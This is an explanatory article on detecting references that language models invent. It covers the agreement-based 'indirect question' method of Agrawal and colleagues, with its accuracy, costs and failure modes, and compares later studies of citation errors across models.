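For each kind of question, the experimenters tried every possible threshold and recorded how many grounded titles it would accept and how many invented ones it would reject. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and the area under it, or AUC, measures the detector's overall performance. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen grounded title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

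For example, Bing found 30 of the 60 GPT-4 titles with published agreement scores, which makes 900 pairs of one grounded and one invented title. The grounded title has the higher score in 793 pairs, the invented title is higher in 35, and the two are equal in 72, mostly because both scores are 0. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (793 + 36) / 900 = 0.92. The AUC for all 1,000 titles was a little lower, at 0.877. The same calculation for ChatGPT's 60 titles gives 0.81, compared with 0.782 for the full set.

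The AUC doesn't depend on the share of titles that are invented, so it allows a fair comparison of different questions on the same model. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because each model judged only its own titles. If GPT-4 has a higher AUC than ChatGPT, it may be better at recognising real works, or its inventions may be easier to spot.

### Results for each model

The table gives the share of invented titles and the AUC of each method. Most of the 95 per cent margins of error are between 0.01 and 0.04.

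| Model | Invented titles | Indirect | Direct, plain | Direct, conversation | Direct, list | Direct, average | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | 0.877 | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.859 | 0.915 | 0.927 |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | 0.782 | 0.540 | 0.610 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.792 |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | 0.695 | 0.555 | 0.588 | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.710 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | 0.658 | 0.504 | 0.631 | 0.572 | 0.658 | 0.702 |
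| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | 0.657 | 0.500 | 0.686 | 0.546 | 0.696 | 0.723 |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.501 | 0.573 | 0.575 |

The indirect question had its largest advantage on ChatGPT, where it reached 0.782 and no version of the direct question exceeded 0.610. Averaging the three direct versions hardly helped. The pattern was the same on GPT-3, with a smaller gap. In the first version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues concluded that their hypothesis appeared to hold for these two models, while the direct questions were similarly effective on GPT-4.

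They later reported that the indirect question was also best on the largest Llama model, but it is safer to call this result a tie. The indirect question scored higher than each direct version taken separately, but its lead over the conversation version is only 0.027, less than the margin of error on either score. The average of the direct versions has the same AUC as the indirect question.

On GPT-4, the plain direct question scored slightly higher than the indirect one, 0.885 against 0.877, but the difference is too small to matter. (These figures come from the paper's chart. Its text has 0.887 and 0.878.) The average of the three direct versions scored higher than either, at 0.915, so a GPT-4 user willing to ask all three would have had little reason to prefer the indirect question on its own.

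The indirect question's AUC was about 0.1 higher on GPT-4 than on ChatGPT, but the plain direct question's AUC rose much more, from 0.540, hardly better than guessing, to 0.885. The paper does not explain why the direct question improved so much. GPT-4 may have been less inclined to say yes whatever the title, but the AUCs alone can't confirm that.

The conversation version was the best single question on the two smaller Llama models, but it reached only 0.686 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.574 on the 7-billion one, where the indirect question was barely better than chance. The experimenters concluded that none of their procedures was effective on these models.

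The plain question has an AUC of exactly 0.500 on both of the smaller Llama models, and the paper could give no margin of error for it. This happens when every title gets the same score, most likely because the models said yes every time. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the different wording of the conversation version alone turned a useless question into the best single question.

The combined score had the highest AUC on all six models, though the gain was usually small. On ChatGPT, for instance, the combined score was 0.01 higher than the indirect question alone. The largest gain was on Llama 2 70B, where the indirect question and the direct average each scored 0.658 and the combination scored 0.702. If both kinds of question had ranked the titles in the same order, combining them would have added nothing, so they must capture partly different information.

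### What a threshold does to a list of references

A user who wants a reading list without invented titles needs to know the false discovery rate, which is the share of titles passing the filter that are invented. Unlike the AUC, this rate depends on the threshold and on the share of invented titles before filtering.

Suppose the user keeps every title with an agreement score of at least 0.5. In the published samples, this keeps 21 of GPT-4's 30 grounded titles and three of its 30 invented ones. Dividing 3 by 24 would give the wrong rate for GPT-4's full output, because the sample has equal numbers of grounded and invented titles and the full output does not. If *h* is the share of titles that are invented before filtering, *a* the share of grounded titles that pass, and *b* the share of invented titles that pass, then

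false discovery rate = *hb* / (*hb* + (1 − *h*)*a*).

For GPT-4, *h* is 0.468, *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.1, which gives 0.0468 / (0.0468 + 0.3724), or about 11 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for ChatGPT.

| | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded titles that pass, out of 30 | 21 | 17 |
| Invented titles that pass, out of 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Share invented before filtering | 46.8% | 59.6% |
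| Expected to pass, per 1,000 titles | 419 | 249 |
| Of these, invented | 47 | 20 |
| **False discovery rate** | **11%** | **8%** |

The filter greatly reduces the share of invented titles in both lists, but it also removes 30 per cent of GPT-4's grounded titles and 43 per cent of ChatGPT's.

ChatGPT's final list has a slightly smaller share of invented titles, even though its AUC is lower. With 30 titles of each kind, the difference could easily be luck. One of the three invented GPT-4 titles that pass scores exactly 0.5. If the user required a score above 0.5, that title would fail, and GPT-4's rate would also be about 8 per cent.

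If three invented titles out of 30 pass the filter, a standard 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from 2 to 27 per cent. GPT-4's false discovery rate could then be anywhere from 3 to 25 per cent, even if the figure for grounded titles were exact. For ChatGPT, with one title out of 30, the rate could be anywhere from almost 0 to about 31 per cent. The samples are enough to show that the filter removes most invented titles, but not which model's filtered list has a smaller share of them.

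Agrawal and colleagues plotted false discovery rates for the full sets of 1,000 titles. On ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, filtering with the indirect question left significantly fewer invented references than filtering with any single direct question, when the filters kept the same number of references. On GPT-4, the two kinds of question gave comparable results.

The results would differ for a bibliography that is mostly sound. If 50 of 1,000 references were invented and titles passed at the same rates as in the GPT-4 sample, the filter would keep 665 real references and five invented ones, a false discovery rate of under 1 per cent. But it would also reject 285 real references along with 45 invented ones. An editor using the method to find suspicious entries would spend most of the time checking real references, whereas someone collecting a few reliable titles from a chatbot might not mind losing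 some good ones.

### What the questions cost

On GPT-4, the indirect question used about 584 tokens per title, including the comparisons between answers. The plain direct question used 288 and the conversation version 312, each for ten answers. The list version used 976, because every one of its ten prompts repeats all five titles. The direct average requires all three versions, so it used about 1,577 tokens, more than the indirect question.

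The combined score requires asking all the direct and indirect questions, which takes about 2,160 tokens per title. On ChatGPT, it used nearly four times as many tokens as the indirect question alone and raised the AUC only from 0.782 to 0.792, which would seldom be worth the extra tokens. The case for using it is stronger on Llama 2 70B.

The experiment on the three OpenAI models cost $412 at prices from May 2023. GPT-3 accounted for $258 of this, GPT-4 for $74 and ChatGPT for $5, and the remaining $75 paid for 3,000 Bing searches. Running every question on GPT-4 cost about 7 cents per title, compared with 2.5 cents for a search. The total does not include the cost of running the Llama models, which ran on a machine with eight graphics processors.

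These sums are small for a single bibliography but would matter more for a chatbot that checked every reference before showing it. GPT-4 used about 105 tokens to list five titles, or 21 per title, so the full check takes roughly a hundred times as many tokens as writing the title.

### Wording, subject and age

Agrawal and colleagues warn that their comparison may depend on how they phrased the questions, and the results for the direct questions support this. Of the three direct versions, the conversation version was the best on five models and the worst on GPT-4. The researchers tried only one wording of the indirect question, so the experiment doesn't show whether another would have done better or worse. This may have put the indirect question at a disadvantage, since the direct question had three chances to suit each model. A user with a new model would also not know in advance which direct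 version to choose, which is a good reason to average them.

All the titles come from computer science. The experimenters note that anyone could rerun the procedure on a different list of topics, but they did not. The results could well differ in a field with less of its literature online, because a model would have had fewer chances to learn who wrote what, and a web search would less reliably show whether a paper exists. Xu and colleagues found that rates of invention varied substantially even between areas of computer science.

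A bigger problem is that all six models date from 2023 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Rao and colleagues cite the experiment but study whether web addresses work, and Naser repeated prompts but did not ask who wrote the cited works.

The closest recent test covers only the direct question. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave twelve models complete bibliography entries and asked for one verdict on each, at temperature 0 and without a search tool. On a set of 1,119 entries, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 per cent of the false ones and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the real entries but missed more than half of the false ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught as many false entries as Claude Opus 4.7 but wrongly flagged 70 per cent of the real ones.

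When a detector gives only a yes-or-no verdict per entry, its AUC is the average of the share of false entries it catches and the share of real entries it passes. The twelve models' AUCs range from 0.60 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.885 because the entries in the newer test include authors and venues, many of the false ones are real papers with a wrong detail, and the models were not judging their own output.

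The spread does show that not all later models match GPT-4's success with the direct question. GPT-5.1, for example, wrongly flagged 41 per cent of the real entries. If the pattern from 2023 still holds, the indirect question should help most with models that judge poorly when asked directly, as it did with ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the models name the same authors each time, so this remains a guess.

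## Invented titles that pass and real papers that fail

Some invented titles pass the indirect-question check because the model names the same authors in every session, and some real works fail it because the model names different authors each time.

### Invented titles that resemble real ones

GPT-4 once invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". When Agrawal and colleagues asked who wrote it, the model named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real book *Introduction to Operations Research*, in all three sessions. For another invented title, "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", the model named John Tukey in two of three sessions, because Tukey wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

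A model predicts the authors from the words of the title. Many texts put "Introduction to Operations Research" next to Hillier and Lieberman, and adding "and Decision Making" apparently barely weakens the link. One author list therefore gets most of the probability, as it would for a real book, and the answers match. Tukey's case is milder because if the third session named other people, the agreement score would be 1/3, too low to pass most thresholds.

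The two invented titles that scored 1 in the published samples also resemble real ones. ChatGPT's "Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries: Technological Challenges and Solutions" adds a subtitle to a real title. GPT-4's "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach" is close to *Enterprise Modeling with 4EM: Perspectives and Method*.

Resembling a real title is seldom enough for an invented one to pass, though. The experimenters searched by hand and found similar real titles (one of them identical) for 31 of the 60 titles that Bing did not find, but 24 of those 31 still scored 0. "Web Application Security: From Concept to Practice" scored 0 even though a work called *Web Application Security* exists. Perhaps so many works use that phrase that it doesn't identify any particular author, whereas 4EM is the name of one specific method.

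Some invented titles pass even though they don't obviously resemble a real one. "Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism" scored 0.78, and the hand search found nothing like it. The subject may have suggested a particular scholar to the language model, or the search may have missed a real work.

### Errors that come back every time

The same thing happens with other kinds of question. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created profiles of 20,000 fictional people and trained small models on half of them. They controlled how often a surname went with a particular attribute, such as a birthplace. The stronger the link, the worse several standard detectors were at spotting the models' false answers.

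The team then asked larger models, including GPT-5, short factual questions ten times each. The most common answer came up more often when many Wikipedia articles mentioned both the question's subject and the answer. On two open models, most detectors were barely better than guessing for the most strongly linked pairs. The rise in repeated answers is more relevant here, because those detectors read the model's internal probabilities and states and did not compare answers.

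Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested methods that do compare answers. Their Scientist QA test has 2,925 questions, each with a description that broadly fits two scientists and one fact that rules out one of them. In their example, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The mention of relativity may make the model more likely to answer Einstein, despite the "not".

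Missing knowledge does not fully explain the mistakes. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered separate questions about both scientists for 76 per cent of the items, but it still chose the wrong scientist on 19 per cent of those items. Nor does general fame explain the mistakes, since every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suspect that the mistakes come from links between particular people and particular facts. That fits the invented titles, where a few distinctive words seem to matter more than a famous field.

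The team tested whether such errors can be detected in answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Its AUC was 0.528, and two other methods based on the model's uncertainty reached 0.552 and 0.580, all close to guessing. A checker that could read both scientists' profiles reached 0.987.

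These results probably overstate the problem for author questions. Scientist QA offers only two names, so any model's two answers will match at least half the time, as with yes-or-no questions. A model asked who wrote an invented paper can name almost anyone. The test also focuses on pairs that are easy to confuse, whereas most invented titles in the published samples got scattered answers. But it does show how badly comparing answers can work when the errors are consistent.

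The frequency of consistent errors in ordinary use depends heavily on the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12 per cent of an older Llama model's false answers on a reading test were identical in all ten runs. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy reached an AUC of only 0.58 on questions chosen because people often get them wrong.

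A larger model may not help. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in 15 samples and in its top choice. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly.

Asking a different model may be more useful. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6 per cent of cases. But near-miss titles could be an exception, because any model trained on enough textbooks and reading lists will have learned to connect operations research with Hillier and Lieberman.

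### Real titles with the wrong authors

A hybrid reference, which attaches false details to a real title, passes because the check covers only the title. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) confirmed that 30 references in computing education papers contained fabricated details. Thirteen appeared to be completely invented. The other 17 were hybrids, all with at least some false author names.

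One of the hybrids cites a real paper, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", with the correct venue and identifier, but credits it to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, three prominent scholars in the field who did not write it.

To catch a hybrid, the user also has to compare the answers with the cited authors, which takes little extra work because the user already has the answers. The table shows how to interpret the result.

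| Answers from separate sessions | Authors in the citation | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | The same | A real work, correctly credited, or an invented title that suggests those authors |
| Agree | Different | A real title with the wrong authors, or an invented title close to a real one |
| Disagree | Any | An invented work, or a real one that the model does not know well |

Comparing author names is sensible. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which describes a tool that checks citations against the Semantic Scholar index, found authorship to be the decisive field. But that tool uses a reliable record for comparison, while the indirect question relies only on the model's memory. Agrawal and colleagues did not test the comparison with cited authors, because they had asked the models only for titles.

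The comparison can't catch everything. If the citation for "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" also named Hillier and Lieberman, every answer would match it. A model that once credited a real paper to the wrong people because the title suggested them could also easily do so again when asked who wrote it.

Partial matches are another difficulty. Seven of the 17 hybrids listed at least one correct author, so accepting any shared name could let those seven through. Requiring identical author lists would reject many sound citations, because models often get a paper's first author right and make up the rest.

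### Inventions that other papers cite

An invented work can also appear in a scholarly index. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) traced a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. The supposed authors had written about related topics, but not this paper. Google Scholar listed it only because other papers cited it.

This invented reference may not have come from a language model, since some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay suspects human error, such as careless copying or confusing two similar papers, but he warns that the citing papers come from such poor sources that their dates may also be wrong.

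He also asked the free version of ChatGPT, which could search the web, to find the paper. It replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it. The indirect question could fail in the same way if the model could search, because three separate sessions might find the same faulty reference list and copy the same names from it. Anyone using the method should therefore turn web search off, since agreement between the sessions may otherwise only reflect a shared source.

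Turning off search doesn't help if the model learned the false entry in training. It would associate the title with the supposed authors just as it does for a real paper, so its answers would match each other and the citation. Ansari thought this had probably happened with "Neuralrgb-d". Tay considered it unlikely in general, because false entries make up a tiny fraction of the training data, but he knew of no direct test.

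Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since provided some evidence in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the team had already identified the missing reference as fabricated. If the models had learned these fabricated references, they should have reproduced some of them.

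Over half of the responses were fabricated, but the models generally made up something new rather than repeating known inventions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the models' titles and the known inventions was 0.34. Only 0.1 per cent of the identifiers overlapped.

This is good evidence that models seldom copy invented references from the literature, but weaker evidence about an invented reference that has been cited dozens of times. Many of the 26 models probably finished training before the papers with these false references came out, and a model can learn little from a reference that appears in only one or two papers. The risk may grow as later models train on more papers like these.

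### Little-known works that fail the check

Real works fail mostly because the model has not learned who wrote them. Ten of the 60 titles that Bing found (eight from ChatGPT and two from GPT-4) had an agreement score of 0. These ten include "Handbook of Imaging Materials", "Higher Order Equational Logic Programming" and "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization". Standard textbooks such as *Database System Concepts* and *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* scored 1.

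The models had produced all ten titles themselves, so they may have learned the titles without the authors' names or put them together by chance from common phrases.

Among GPT-4.1's records that matched a real paper, those for more highly cited papers tended to be more accurate. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) found a correlation of 0.75 (where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) between the logarithm of a paper's citation count and the record's similarity to the genuine entry. The partly wrong records tended to have the right title, year and first author, with plausible details filling in the rest.

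The model had chosen these papers itself, and half of them had more than about 800 citations. Most papers are cited far less. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) kept 1.92 million papers from a random sample, half of which had no more than seven citations. They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who had written 9,108 of these papers, which covered eight sciences and a range of citation counts.

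For papers with at most two citations, almost all the names each of the three models gave were wrong. The table gives the average share of names that did not belong to the paper's real authors.

| Citations | Wrong names |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 98% |
| 17–32 | 94% |
| 129–256 | 86% |
| 513–1,024 | 70% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 58% |
| More than 4,096 | 24% |

Even for papers with 1,000 to 2,000 citations, over half the names were wrong, whereas Niimi found nearly word-for-word records at that level. Much of the gap probably comes from how the papers were chosen, since a model asked for recommendations tends to suggest papers it has memorized. Niimi also scored records by overall similarity, so a mostly correct entry could score well despite a wrong co-author.

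The method should therefore raise fewer false alarms on titles that a chatbot has just suggested than on someone else's bibliography. A bibliography isn't a random sample of papers either, because highly cited papers appear in more reference lists. A rough calculation from the citation counts in Zhong and colleagues' collection suggests that about four fifths of all citations go to papers cited more than 32 times. But only about a sixth go to papers cited more than 512 times, and the models got most author names wrong below that level.

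Zhong and colleagues measured whether the names were correct, but not whether they stayed the same between sessions. A real paper fails the check if the wrong names vary and passes if they repeat, but comparing the repeated names with the cited authors would then suggest an error in a correct reference.

They also gave GPT-4o four author lists to choose from. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79 per cent after a correction for guessing, far above chance. The researchers conclude that the model often has the information but can't retrieve it. That may be partly true, but the wrong lists in the main test were random names from the same field, so a real team might stand out because, for example, its members come from the same country. In harder versions of the test, accuracy stayed well above chance, though it dropped when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the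 first author.

Some obscure papers that fail the open question might pass a multiple-choice one. But multiple choice would be a risky test of existence, because a model forced to choose will also pick an author list for an invented title.

Made-up co-authors lower the agreement score even when the model partly remembers a paper. In the biomedical study by Topaz and colleagues, the author list was right in only 51.7 per cent of the references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The rest usually had the correct first author followed by invented co-authors. If three sessions each name the correct first author and two co-authors that no other session names, any two lists share one name out of three. The agreement score is then about 0.33, and the real paper fails a threshold of 0.5.

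Comparing only the first authors would let such a paper pass. But an invented title that suggests one well-known person, as the Tukey example did, would also pass more easily.

How often this matters will depend on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about equally often, in 77.6 and 76.6 per cent of their responses. But Opus 4.6 listed the authors correctly for 78.7 per cent of those papers, and Sonnet 4.5 for only 28.7 per cent. A user who compared only how often the models invent references would see little reason to prefer Opus 4.6, but it should be much better for the indirect question.

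### Refusals, similar names and doubtful labels

A model that often declines to answer creates a different kind of false alarm. In the biomedical study, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to supply a reference in 52.1 per cent of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9 per cent. The other 24 models declined less than 3 per cent of the time. Any comparison with a refusal scores 0, so refusals can make a real paper fail. If a model declined half the time regardless of the title, it would give names in all three sessions for only one title in eight.

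Refusals are unlikely to be that random, since a model presumably declines more often when it doesn't recognise a work. They are still far from a perfect guide, because when Claude Opus 4.8 did answer, 21.3 per cent of its references were fabricated. It would make more sense to report refusals separately than to count them as disagreement, because "I don't know who wrote this" is a different result from three conflicting lists. Zhong and colleagues gave their models no option to decline, so the models' error rates may also be higher than an ordinary chatbot's.

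Matching names can introduce errors that affect some groups more than others. Besides the risk for groups whose names vary less, Agrawal and colleagues warn that a model may not recognise some names as likely authors. Matching by surname and initial would confuse Wei Zhang with Wen Zhang, so two conflicting answers would seem to agree. Matching answers can also seem to conflict because they spell a name differently, which often happens when names come from a different script.

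Asking for full first names, as Agrawal and colleagues did, should reduce the first problem. Zhong and colleagues count two names as the same if the surname and first initial match. They also had GPT-4o match the names, and for about 97 per cent of papers the two methods gave error rates within 0.1 of each other. This is reassuring overall, but it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements mainly affect certain groups.

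The names that models make up could add to the imbalance. Zhong and colleagues sorted surnames by likely origin and found that invented names had about the same overall mix as real authors' names. When each distinct name was counted only once, however, Russian and French names were scarcer than in the real literature. If a model reuses a small set of names for some groups, its answers about invented works will match by chance more often. Neither team measured how often the agreement score fails for different groups, so the size of any bias is unknown.

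Some apparent mistakes and successes may also come from labelling errors. Bing wrongly labelled GPT-4's title on intellectual property law as invented. The title scored 0, which counted as a correct rejection but was really a false alarm.

Labelling errors can also make the method look more accurate than it is. The four experts agreed to count a title as invented if it left out a real work's subtitle. By that standard, ChatGPT's "An Introduction to Topology and its Applications" is invented, because the real title continues with "A new approach". Two more of its titles differ from anything the hand search found. "Linear logic and its applications" lacks the first word of the real title, and the title on quantum entanglement matched only a news headline. Bing had found all three, and all three scored above 0.5. Relabelling them as invented would raise the number of invented ChatGPT titles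 that pass a threshold of 0.5 from one to four, out of 18 that pass.

A reader might not care about a missing subtitle, since the title is still enough to find the right book. But in samples of 30, a few decisions about how to count such cases can change the results considerably.

### Which mistake costs more

For someone collecting titles from a chatbot, passing an invented title is a worse mistake than rejecting a real one, because they may spend time looking for the invented work or cite it without having seen it. Near-miss titles do less harm, since anyone who searches for the invented operations research book will probably find the real one.

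The stakes are much higher when an editor suspects an author of citing invented works, because the author now risks the penalties that Denny and colleagues describe. ACM, the main society for computing researchers, says that problems caused by AI in a paper may lead to retraction, arXiv has proposed lengthy bans, and at least one journal won't let authors resubmit a paper that contained fabricated references.

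The chance that a title with a given score is invented also differs between the two situations. In the published samples, 26 of GPT-4's 30 invented titles scored 0, compared with two of its 30 grounded ones, so a score of 0 is about 13 times as likely for an invented title. The odds that a title scoring 0 is invented are therefore about 13 times the odds before the check.

| Share of references that are invented | Chance that a title scoring 0 is invented |
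|---|---|
| 46.8% (GPT-4's own suggestions) | 92% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 1% | 12% |

A reader who throws out a title that scores 0 will usually be right. But in a bibliography where 5 per cent of the references are invented, an editor who accused the author on the same evidence would be wrong more often than not. ChatGPT's scores are weaker evidence, because eight of its grounded titles also scored 0. If 5 per cent of references were invented, the chance that a title scoring 0 was one of them would be only about 13 per cent.

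Even these figures are probably higher than an editor would get. They come from titles that the models suggested themselves, and an author's bibliography is likely to contain more works that the model can't identify. Real references would look especially suspicious if the author specializes in a small field or cites many recent papers.

Denny and colleagues' search shows that real references can look invented, even when there are good records to check them against. They began with 464 references that had inconsistent authors or a title they could not match automatically. After checking by hand, they confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. Their standard was deliberately strict, so they may have missed some invented references, but many of the rest were real works with faulty database records, unusual formatting or ordinary human errors.

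An editor can still use the indirect question to decide which references to look up first. If a reference can't be found, the fair next step is to ask the author for a copy of the work. A low agreement score should never be grounds for an accusation.

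## Asking about year, venue or identifier instead of authors

A model that has not learned who wrote a real paper may still give other details correctly, such as the year or journal. Agrawal and colleagues asked only about authors, but suggested also asking about the year or venue (the journal or conference that published the work).

A detail has to meet three conditions to be useful. The model must be able to recall it for real works, or they will fail the check. Its guesses about invented works must rarely match, because matching guesses would let those works pass. The detail must also have a single right answer, because a model that has learned two may give a different one in each session.

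The main weakness of asking about authors is recall. Guessed names vary widely, and a paper usually keeps its authors when it moves from a preprint to a journal. But reference lists sometimes disagree about who wrote a paper. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's record and found errors in the author field in 225, most often missing names. A model trained on such references may have seen several versions of a paper's author list.

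### Years, venues and identifiers

Years are easy to compare, but only a few are plausible for most titles. If a model's guesses are spread evenly over five years, two answers match 20 per cent of the time (5 × 0.2² = 0.2), compared with 5 per cent for the twenty equally likely author lists in the earlier example. Three answers all match 4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.25 per cent.

Real guesses are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If the model gave one year a probability of 60 per cent, all three answers would match more than a fifth of the time.

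GPT-4.1's references suggest that models guess years. Among the 68 partly wrong records, Niimi found that the model was more likely to get the title and first author right for highly cited papers, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.50, but the correlation for the year was only 0.04. He suggests that the model picks a year when research on the topic was active instead of recalling the paper's date.

The prompt was a request for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023, which may have contributed to the wrong years. The four faulty records that Niimi analyses in detail are all dated 2023, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022. Anyone asking a model about years would have to leave such hints out of the prompt.

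Venues have a similar problem, because a subfield may have only a handful of leading journals and conferences. If ten venues were equally likely, two guesses would match one time in ten. If the model named the same leading conference half the time, two guesses would match at least one time in four.

Questions about venue or year also often have more than one right answer. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, the same paper may appear on arXiv, at a workshop, at a conference and in a journal, in different years. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, looked for separate versions of 997 papers and found more than one for 13 per cent overall and for 45 per cent of those on quantum computing. If a model names the preprint archive half the time and the journal the other half, its three answers match only one time in four, even though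 all are right.

Guessed identifiers, such as DOIs, the codes that publishers register for each paper, should seldom match, because a single different character makes a different code. But to give the right DOI, the model has to reproduce a long and often arbitrary string. Rao and Callison-Burch cite an earlier test of chatbots in which only 16 to 20 per cent of the DOIs were right, even for real papers. A preprint can also have a different DOI from the published version. Matching DOIs would be good evidence that a work exists, but most real works would probably fail this test.

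### Which details models get right

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models with publicly downloadable weights write 108,000 references from memory. They asked for 5, 10 or 15 references at a time on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles. They checked each field of every reference against OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, and had another model search the web to settle doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93 per cent.

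Authors were the least accurate field for every model and every list length. In lists of 15, no model got the authors right more than 14 per cent of the time. In lists of five, accuracy ranged from 8 to 20 per cent. Citation style made almost no difference, but the first two references in a list were more accurate than the later ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch got a very different result for authors. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, on 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave each model each paper's title and first author and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a common file format for references. The table shows how often each detail was right in the two studies.

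| Detail | Nine open-weight models, lists of 15, no search | Three models with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3–13% | 91% |
| Title | 11–40% | 81% |
| Year | 22–41% | 88% |
| Venue | 13–39% | 88% |
| DOI | 6–54% | 76% |

Much of the difference between the two studies' results for authors comes from their set-ups. In the BibTeX study, the prompt already contained the first author's name, and the field counted as correct if that surname matched. Accuracy fell to 79.6 per cent when all the surnames had to match. The models could also look papers up, and every paper was real. In the other study, many of the titles were invented, so no author list could have been correct for them.

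In the BibTeX study, all three models were less accurate on the journal issue number than on the DOI, with overall accuracy of 72.0 per cent and 75.5 per cent respectively. For papers from 2025 and 2026, page numbers were the worst field, at 41.4 per cent. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) wrongly cites the study as finding that the DOI is consistently the worst field, perhaps because the study's review of earlier work describes the DOI as the weakest.

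Many of these errors were omissions. The models left out 16.0 per cent of the DOIs and 24.9 per cent of the issue numbers. In an agreement test, a blank answer would count as a refusal.

In the study of open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 53.5 per cent of its DOIs right but only 40.2 per cent of its titles. Chen and colleagues think the model memorised unusually many identifiers. But they looked up references by DOI first, so a working DOI attached to the wrong title may have counted as correct.

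The same model got 13.1 per cent of its author lists right. Even if all those lists belonged to correct titles, about two thirds of its correct titles had the wrong authors. The same calculation gives minimums of between 55 and 80 per cent for the other models. A model can therefore produce a real title without being able to name its authors.

However, these figures don't show how often the indirect question would raise a false alarm. Chen and colleagues measured what models wrote when given a topic, not what they recalled when given a title. Their models had to fill in five fields for each reference, in lists of up to 15. The indirect question involves one title and asks only for the authors, which may be easier. The researchers also did not ask about the same title again in separate sessions.

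Author lists are also harder to get completely right because they are longer. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of getting each of five names right, independently, it would get the whole list right only 33 per cent of the time. The agreement score would penalise mistakes less because it counts partial overlap.

Results from open-weight models may not carry over to closed ones. *EconCausal* (2025) gave 19 models short descriptions of 68 economics and finance studies and tested whether they could identify the papers. On average, the closed models correctly named the title, journal and at least one author for 22.7 per cent of the studies, compared with 0.6 per cent for the open-weight models.

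### Separate signals inside the model

Chen and colleagues also looked for signs of these errors inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fed the finished references back into the model and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the numbers that each layer computes for every token to predict whether a field was correct. They trained each probe on only one field, such as the authors' names, and tested it on references from new topics.

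The probes worked well on the field they were trained on, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92. On other fields, the AUCs were only 0.46 to 0.59, close to guessing. For example, a probe that could detect wrong authors was almost useless for detecting wrong titles.

This makes unstable answers about authors weaker evidence that a title is invented. If the model had a single internal signal for made-up references, a probe trained on authors should have detected it in titles too. The results fit a model that stores titles and authors separately and can have learned a title well without learning who wrote the paper.

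But the probes' failure to transfer doesn't prove that the errors are unrelated. The model may represent names and digits so differently that a probe trained on one fails on the other for that reason alone. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, the probes transferred noticeably better, so the separation varies between models.

The errors can also occur together. In the BibTeX study, when the authors were wrong, the title was also wrong 71 per cent of the time and the venue 77 per cent. When the title was wrong, the authors were wrong only 33 per cent of the time, largely because small differences in wording or formatting counted as title errors. These figures come from models with web search, so they may not apply to models answering from memory.

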